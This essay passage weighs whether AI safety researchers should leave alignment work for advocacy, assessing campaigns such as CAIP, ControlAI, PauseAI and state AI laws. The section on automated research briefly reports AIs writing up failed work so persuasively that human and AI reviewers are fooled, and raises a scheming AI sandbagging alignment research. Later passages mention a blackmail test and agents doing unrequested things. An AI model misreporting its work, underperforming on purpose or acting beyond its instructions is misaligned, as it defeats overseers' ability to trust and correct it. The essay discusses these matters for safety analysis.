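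Besides pay, AI companies offer researchers access to the systems they need to study and influence over what happens to those systems. Joe Carlsmith had led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution, the document on which Kutasov and colleagues based some of their training.

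Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 to help oversee safety. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it acted well.

Holly Elmore thinks such hopes are naive. In her view, people who try to change the industry from within soon adopt its outlook and help each other rationalise it. Linch, the Effective Altruism Forum commenter who had disputed the arithmetic of buying time, reported a smaller change of this kind, becoming much more positive about advertising after starting work at Google and slowly growing cynical again after leaving. This is a single anecdote, but it shows why a safety researcher's confidence in their own employer deserves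 somewhat less weight. Elmore's beliefs about the companies are open to the same suspicion, since she runs a group that campaigns against them.

### The hope that AI will do the research

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) relies heavily on AI systems doing alignment research. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Patel summarised the plan as hoping that AIs would find a solution while AI was rapidly improving itself.

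By August 2026, AI could do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in other models, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the results to improve it. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The winning methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

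The agents had public benchmarks that measured each fault. Harder problems, such as how to supervise an AI that knows more than its supervisors, have no such benchmarks, so a person has to judge the research. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs sometimes write up their work so persuasively that reviewers believe it succeeded when it didn't. This sometimes happened even when the reviewer was an AI instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. A scheming AI might also do poor alignment research on purpose. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a method of testing for this, published in June 2026.

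Automation could therefore be a reason to stay in technical research or to leave it. If AI agents can fix well-measured faults better than experts, a researcher who specialises in such faults may soon be more useful elsewhere, perhaps in governance. Researchers who can check the agents' work, or who study problems the agents handle badly, have the best reason to stay. The hope of automation also strengthens the case that Larsen and colleagues made for a late delay.

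### Richard Ngo's warning

In 2023 Richard Ngo criticised people in AI safety who thought technical progress on alignment was hopeless. Ngo worked at OpenAI and added a note about this conflict of interest at Linch's suggestion. He called their view unreasonable because people have often badly underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow and how many problems it would solve. He wrote that a few years before aeroplanes, nuclear energy and the great increases in food production, eminent people would have considered many other problems easier than these. He suspected that effective altruists had made the same mistake about malaria by promoting bednets when they might have concentrated on vaccines and gene drives.

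One critic asked why faster progress should be a source of hope, since people who underestimate scientific progress in general may also underestimate how soon companies will build dangerous AI. The critic thought building dangerous AI was easier than solving alignment. Ngo answered that nobody knows which is easier. Another critic pointed out that building superintelligence too early could be fatal, whereas solving alignment too early does no harm. This critic also doubted that optimists would stay optimistic if they were sure they had less than two years.

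Ngo's argument from history is a good reply to people who are certain that alignment will fail, but a weaker one to pessimists who worry about the deadline, because researchers could solve the problem too late. That worry had become much harder to ignore by November 2026, when Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

Ngo also worried about how campaigning might change the people who did it. He sketched two deliberately exaggerated futures for AI safety. In the good one, people in the field are fascinated by how AI works, and their understanding leads to better policy. In the bad one, they resemble the gloomier environmentalists, feel guilty about paying for ChatGPT and exaggerate risks to win support. He feared that people who thought the problem was almost infinitely hard would end up opposing the most productive research, as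 some environmentalists oppose nuclear power or carbon capture for not solving the "real problem".

Ngo also wanted AI to progress more slowly. He asked pause campaigners to protect the field's culture, because he thought people do their best research when the problem itself excites them. He did not ask anyone to stop campaigning.

One reply reversed the two stories. In its version, technical researchers might make slow progress on interpretability, attract talented people who then go on to make AI more capable, and fail to prevent disaster. Campaigners might repeat the environmental movement's successes, such as laws, treaties and hundreds of billions of dollars for clean technology. Ngo accepted that climate activists had done well at getting money into renewable energy, but he thought alignment research would be harder to speed up this way because progress is harder to measure, money is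 less of a bottleneck and the problem changes faster.

Others who replied rejected the choice between the two cultures. One said activists could adopt the true beliefs and leave the false ones, so they should call interpretability a public relations exercise only if it is one. Another thought campaigning could also be fun and full of interesting problems.

Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) comes closest to answering Ngo's fear of a badly steered movement. Grace thinks that failing to stop dangerous AI would be far worse than stopping too much, and that people would be unlikely to abandon a useful technology for very long. She also disagrees with people who treat the public as a "wild and crazy god" whose awakening could have any result. But these arguments mostly don't answer Ngo's narrower point about research culture, since a movement could win a pause and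 still use it badly.

### Whether campaigners should support the research

Elmore and Ngo disagree most about what researchers can achieve before a pause. Elmore expects very little useful work until then, and regards the field's focus on alignment as a relic of a time when AGI seemed further away and government action seemed impossible. Ngo thinks researchers need to experiment on real systems. When one critic asked about banning all AI experiments until scholars had agreed on a safe plan, Ngo compared it to asking medieval theologians to work out physics without experiments. Elmore's proposal is less extreme than that ban, because researchers could keep studying existing models during a pause.

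The results of Kutasov and colleagues suggest that she is too pessimistic about research before a pause, at least for today's models. Her suspicion that safety research often helps companies sell AI is better supported. While leading alignment research at OpenAI, Christiano helped invent a way of training models on human feedback, which companies then used to make chatbots more useful. Ngo agrees that the line between safety research and capabilities research is blurred, but concludes that society should not use it to decide which research to allow. He argued that researchers would get nothing done if they had to prove that their work would never make AI more capable.

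PauseAI US took a position between the two at its 2026 Washington conference, where it told volunteers that it cautiously supported some technical safety work. A commenter on one attendee's account of the conference called that position insane. The commenter argued that a few worried people can't bring about a pause by leaving AI research, because plenty of unworried people will carry on and computing power gets cheaper every year. The commenter thought that only an international agreement could stop them, and that if one might never come, people should do alignment research even when it also makes AI somewhat more capable.

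The attendee, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, supported many kinds of alignment research, including much of interpretability, but expected most of them to fail. The attendee objected to work that mainly speeds up AI under the name of safety, and gave automating AI research as an example. This objection largely rules out the plan Carlsmith relies on. Ngo's prediction that activists would turn against productive research had come only partly true, because the group was wary of technical work but had not rejected it.

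A related dispute, about whether safety researchers should leave AI companies, began in October. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) criticized the view, which he called SURA, that companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, and that safety-minded employees should quit. He agreed that a global pause gave the best chance of survival, but thought the field had swung too far towards it. He wanted a backup plan in which careful companies build up a lead, pause together just before superintelligence, and use the lead to work on alignment. That plan would fail if the best alignment researchers had already resigned.

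In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company would stop making its models more capable, move the staff doing that work to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stopped. Such a pause would increase the number of alignment researchers, at least for a time. Irving leads an alignment organisation, so his case for a pause didn't come from giving up on alignment research.

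By late November, some of the disagreement had narrowed. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) revised their statements in response to each other until both were ready to publish. They reported that they had convinced each other on many points.

### Moves back, and technical work for governments

Christiano is the clearest example of someone returning from government to alignment research. At ARC he wants to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, and use that explanation to predict when it will misbehave. He gives this work about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he thinks the next few years' work might cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

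That is tiny, but so are the likely effects of most campaigns. On Greenblatt's revised estimates, a campaign would have to raise the chance of a strong international agreement by about 1.5 percentage points to achieve the same reduction. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt and ARC's director start from different levels of risk, and because the director's figure is a guess he made in a post advertising jobs at ARC.

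In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also asks, "What are we buying time for?" He expects that even successful efforts would gain months or years, much of it spent on emergencies. AI assistants might still do poor strategic and conceptual work then, so he wants a plan ready beforehand. Larsen and colleagues had expected those assistants to make a late delay especially valuable. If Christiano is right, the value of that delay depends partly on research done now.

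He still works on governance one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he told Patel that the companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and secrets from theft. A headcount based on his main job would miss both the government work and his support for such a pause. Irving also left a government institute to lead alignment research, although his work in government had been technical too. The two cases suggest that some moves into government are temporary, so counting only departures from alignment research will exaggerate the loss.

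Other researchers contribute to governance while continuing technical work. In March 2026, Willison quoted a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. Kutasov and colleagues then used the same exercise to improve alignment training. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a team that tests what AI can do and turns the findings into evidence for policy and national security officials. Such researchers have good reason to stay in a laboratory even if they think only governments can prevent a catastrophe.

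A pause would also need technical staff. Governments that agreed to halt dangerous training would want a way to catch anyone who continued in secret, and Alexander lists treaty verification technology among the things people should prepare now. At its Washington conference, PauseAI US told volunteers to assure congressional offices that verification was possible because the supply of advanced chips depends on a few bottlenecks. Verification would still require people to design the inspections and build the equipment, and lobbyists are unlikely to have those skills.

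## What the advocacy has achieved and what it has cost

Larsen and colleagues justified leaving alignment research on the grounds that doing so would help delay dangerous AI. By that standard, the campaigns have to delay it, or at least change decisions that could. Advocates can easily show that they held meetings, collected signatures and organised protests. They can also point to a few decisions they influenced, mainly the wording of some bills and two state laws. It is much harder to show that they have delayed frontier AI by even a week.

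### CAIP's 406 meetings

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held 406 meetings with congressional staff in the two years before its money ran out. Congress has 535 voting members, so CAIP averaged less than one meeting per office. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, estimated that an average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and a single meeting could use up all of it. CAIP also held eight briefings, which reached more than 150 staffers, and an event where AI safety teams demonstrated some of the risks.

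The best evidence of CAIP's influence is that congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, or one bill for every 135 meetings. The edits included wider powers for a safety office, financial independence for safety officials, and new authority for agencies that could use it well. CAIP does not seem to have reported that any of the three bills became law, and Congress passed no major law on frontier AI in those years. Without CAIP, the offices would probably have written weaker versions of the same bills, with no noticeable difference to AI companies.

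Other signs of influence are weaker. CAIP publicly endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It also endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman who later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments. His letter used language similar to CAIP's candidate questionnaire, but he had already pledged to make AI safety a priority, so he might well have written the letter anyway.

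CAIP's most ambitious proposal was to license frontier AI, with evaluations by independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. Congress did not take it up. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar, an agency that could stop a company from training a model. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this close to a licence to train. Anthropic has its own policy staff and its own reasons for the proposal, so the similarity is poor evidence that CAIP persuaded anyone.

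A former employee of CAIP admitted that nobody really knows how much it achieved, and thought its main value was in relationships that would have been useful at a critical moment. Such a moment arguably came in September 2026, over a year after CAIP closed.

### ControlAI among British and Canadian legislators

ControlAI started approaching British legislators in December 2024 with no contacts among them. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff did most of this work. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, who judged the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics. Both disclose that they belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

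They compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Some of the others recruited only MPs, while ControlAI's total also includes peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI compares less well when only MPs are counted. Its Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, which suggests about 46 were MPs.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
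|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (superintelligence) | about 46 | 16 months | 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |

ControlAI's rate is ordinary by this measure, though its subject was much less familiar. The People's Pledge began when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, whereas only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began. ControlAI's small team did well to persuade 46 MPs to put their names to such an unusual worry.

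They signed a fairly mild statement, warning that superintelligent AI would compromise national security and asking the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. It doesn't mention a pause or a ban. The government made that promise before ControlAI approached anyone, and still has not kept it.

Some supporters have gone further and proposed legislation. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI says it advised on the amendment. On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it. The government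 refused. Backbench bills rarely become law without the government's help, so this one seems unlikely to pass.

Without ControlAI, there would probably have been no such bill in 2026, and far fewer politicians would have used the word "superintelligence" in public. ControlAI is less likely to have changed what the government did. The letter to Andy Burnham also asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and in November he promised something similar. But the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), traces his concern to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Politicians seldom credit campaigners, so this doesn't rule out some influence, but the institute and the companies had much better access. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings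 between ministers and the AI industry, and about one with ControlAI.

In Canada, one ControlAI employee, Samuel Buteau, met about 100 legislators in nine months. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), these meetings led to a series of parliamentary hearings, whose witnesses included Buteau, Andrea Miotti, Connor Leahy and Malo Bourgon. Canadian legislators would probably have held hearings on AI anyway, but might not have invited so many people who think it could kill everyone. The hearings have not yet produced a law.

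### What a conversation can change

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues for repeated meetings using a doorstep study that the American political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published in 2020. In the study, 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. The canvassers used deep canvassing, in which they listened without judging and exchanged stories with the voter. In the first experiment, attitudes changed slightly, and the change lasted at least four months. Otherwise similar conversations that used only arguments had no measurable effect.

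The effect, about 0.08 standard deviations, would raise public support for a policy from 50% to about 53%. Nearly half of the British legislators who hadn't already supported ControlAI's campaign signed after a meeting. If the meetings had only had an effect of that size, the roughly 160 ControlAI held would have produced about five new supporters.

This does not mean that ControlAI's staff are many times more persuasive than the best canvassers. Legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. Most of these politicians had also never thought about superintelligence, whereas voters already have firm views about immigrants. The outcomes differ too, because a politician may sign a statement out of politeness and then forget about it, without changing their attitude. Nobody randomly chose which legislators to meet, so there is no comparison group.

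The doorstep results therefore don't reliably predict how many officials will sign something, but they are more useful as a warning that a short meeting may not affect them deeply. CAIP averaged less than one meeting per office, so it could rarely arrange the repeated meetings that Segerie recommends. But an advocate doesn't always need to change attitudes. As CAIP's three edits show, a congressional aide who already wants a safety office can accept a better definition of its powers after one conversation.

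Asking voters to write to legislators was less efficient. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatories.

PauseAI relies more on this kind of public pressure. Its largest protest by mid-2026, held in London with other groups, drew about 300 people, according to da Rui and Fournes. This was much larger than the local chapter's earlier protests, but marches in London about the war in Gaza had drawn 300,000. The protest does not seem to have changed any official decision.

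PauseAI's British chapter had more obvious success with its open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The letter accused Google of breaking a promise by releasing a Gemini model before publishing full safety information about it. *TIME* covered the complaint. Google had published a safety report on the model by then, so the letter could at most have made the company more careful about later releases. Da Rui and Fournes would judge the group by a different standard, since they want the public organised before the next crisis.

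### California and New York

Safety groups had more influence in the states. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which means they help a legislator write and promote it. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Economic Security Action California, and the youth group Encode sponsored SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire independent auditors. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not companies used them for anything risky.

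Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency. SB 53 followed much of that advice. Encode and Economic Security Action California sponsored this bill too, with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The largest developers must now publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's audits or shutdown requirement.

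Without these groups, California would probably still have passed laws on deepfakes and discrimination, but it might not have passed SB 53, its 2025 law on catastrophic risk. That law is the advocates' strongest claim to have influenced a decision. It had less effect on the companies, because most of the leading ones had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish protocols like those it requires. SB 53 mainly makes that promise harder to abandon. Adoption pessimists can count this as progress, but alignment pessimists gain very little from it, since a company that publishes its protocol may still train whatever it likes.

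New York's RAISE Act, which Encode and the Secure AI Project also supported, went through a similar change. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. New York added a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill with Andrew Gounardes, has a degree in computer science and might have proposed something like it without encouragement. With California's law to copy, New York could well have ended up with similar rules anyway.

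Amodei now wants both laws strengthened. The states' activity also provoked opposition, including Leading the Future's campaign against Bores and Donald Trump's order to curtail state AI laws.

### The research that movers did not do

Of the advocacy's downsides, the loss of research is probably the easiest to exaggerate. If each of the six movers identified earlier gave up three years of alignment work, the field lost 18 researcher-years. The 300 technical researchers of 2022 could have made up that work if AI development had been delayed by about 22 days, and the 600 of 2025 could do so in 11. The true number of movers is higher but unknown. If it were 30, the delay needed to break even would be 55 to 110 days.

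These figures treat all researchers as equally productive. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had lost hope in their own research programme before they turned to campaigning, so by their own judgement they gave up very little. Much more is lost when someone with a promising idea leaves research. If Paul Christiano's estimate of what the Alignment Research Center can achieve is right, sending its researchers to lobby Congress would be a serious mistake.

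Segerie argues that AI will speed up technical research much more than agreement between people, so human effort should move towards persuasion. Results from Chen and colleagues' agents support the claim about technical research, but a good lobbyist can't easily judge such agents' work on harder problems. Recruiting newcomers is the best way to limit the loss to alignment research, because a former congressional aide who becomes an AI lobbyist takes nobody away from it.

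### Parties, bad laws and a faster race

Political campaigning can also make AI safety the cause of one party, which the other then opposes. The proposed American ban on superintelligence shows this risk, as its backers are leading progressives, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but their bills will still need a Republican president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

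A cause that depends on one party can lose much of its support when that party loses seats. The Conservative Environment Network, a British group, had more than 130 MPs at its peak but only 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has avoided depending on one party by recruiting from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party.

Green-Lowe thinks advocates can learn to avoid sounding partisan in about four hours of training. He tells them to insist on sponsors from both parties, hire staff from both, and stop comparing AI to global warming or COVID. This should prevent careless mistakes, but training can't stop a senator from adopting the cause. CAIP's defenders seem right that AI would have become partisan anyway, though there are exceptions. Josh Hawley, a Republican, joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing mandatory tests for loss of control,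 against the direction of his own party's administration.

Legislators might also pass a bad law and then leave it in place. The superintelligence ban might be such a law if, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) claims, it would cover AI already in use. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, thinks governments are so likely to choose badly that light regulation is safer. The advocates are still changing their minds about what to ask for. In September 2026 Amodei suggested either limiting the computing power used for research or blocking models that become too capable without adequate safeguards. By the end of November he preferred the second, so if Congress had quickly passed a limit on computing power, it would have chosen the option he no longer favoured.

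CAIP tried to prevent this problem in its model law. The law relied partly on computing power to decide which models were dangerous, but a new office would have updated the thresholds, and citizens could have petitioned it about new threats. Green-Lowe also argued that even an imperfect law would be worth the money. He estimated that it would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion, while a 0.1% chance of saving a billion lives, valued at only $1 million each, would be worth $1 trillion.

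The calculation shows that the cost of compliance is a weak objection, but it doesn't address Ball's worry that a bad law could block a better one or make the danger worse. In that case the 0.1% might be smaller, or negative. Segerie responds to Ball more directly, arguing that the risk of a takeover is close to 50% and that at those odds doing nothing is far more dangerous than choosing the wrong rule. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% could reasonably side with Ball.

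A failed campaign can also do harm. After the veto of SB 1047, the policy commentator Anton Leicht warned that if even California rejected a safety law, politicians elsewhere would think the case for such laws must be weak. Green-Lowe replied that any serious bill would have met the same opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, who would not have overlooked such a bill. The next year's events favour Green-Lowe, since California and New York both passed laws, though weaker ones.

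Richard Ngo raised the more worrying possibility that a campaign can bring about what it opposes. He argued that when advocates raise the alarm without concrete proposals, their listeners respond by racing to build AI or by founding another AI company, as happened with OpenAI. Segerie saw a milder version in 2026. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, European officials pushed harder for their own AI, and safety seemed to become a lower priority for them.

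Segerie agrees with part of Ngo's argument but replies that advocates now have plenty of concrete proposals, including enforcing existing European and state rules. PauseAI asks for a binding treaty and never for one country to stop alone, partly so that nobody can use its warnings as a reason to beat China. This helps only if listeners remember the proposal along with the warning. A politician who hears that superintelligence will be immensely powerful and that a treaty is unlikely still has a reason to want their own country to have it first.

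### Whether anyone has delayed frontier AI

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for a slower pace. Amodei published an essay in the morning, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed it by evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Anthropic reported introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait probably delays progress by less than 14 days, because Anthropic's researchers can do other work in the meantime. It is unclear how much time OpenAI lost, because neither the length of its pause nor what its staff did instead is known.

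These are the closest things to an actual delay, and it is doubtful that advocates caused them. Parekh reported in late September that OpenAI's pause was its second since July and came while OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI agents had done things nobody asked for. Those episodes were reason enough to stop training, even without a campaign. The companies' own staff also applied pressure through the July letter described in Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

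Advocates may have helped indirectly. Berkowitz suggests that the executives wanted to avoid a crackdown designed by others, and mentions Bernie Sanders's proposed ban as the extreme alternative. Campaigners had helped make such bans thinkable. But Berkowitz also lists the unpopularity of data centres, public panic about doom and the approaching midterm elections, and nobody can say how much each contributed. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected that the executives wanted rules that would protect their own companies. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

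Amodei has also said that a slowdown in democracies could gain little time, because he expects Chinese projects to overtake American companies if they slow down by more than their lead over China. A longer delay would require an agreement with China, which the campaigns have not obtained.

Three years of advocacy have not measurably delayed frontier AI. Advocacy may have had a small indirect effect, but no one has shown that it caused even the 11 to 22 days of delay needed to make up for the research that six people gave up when they left technical alignment work. Burnham said in November 2026 that AI was advancing much faster than anyone had expected.
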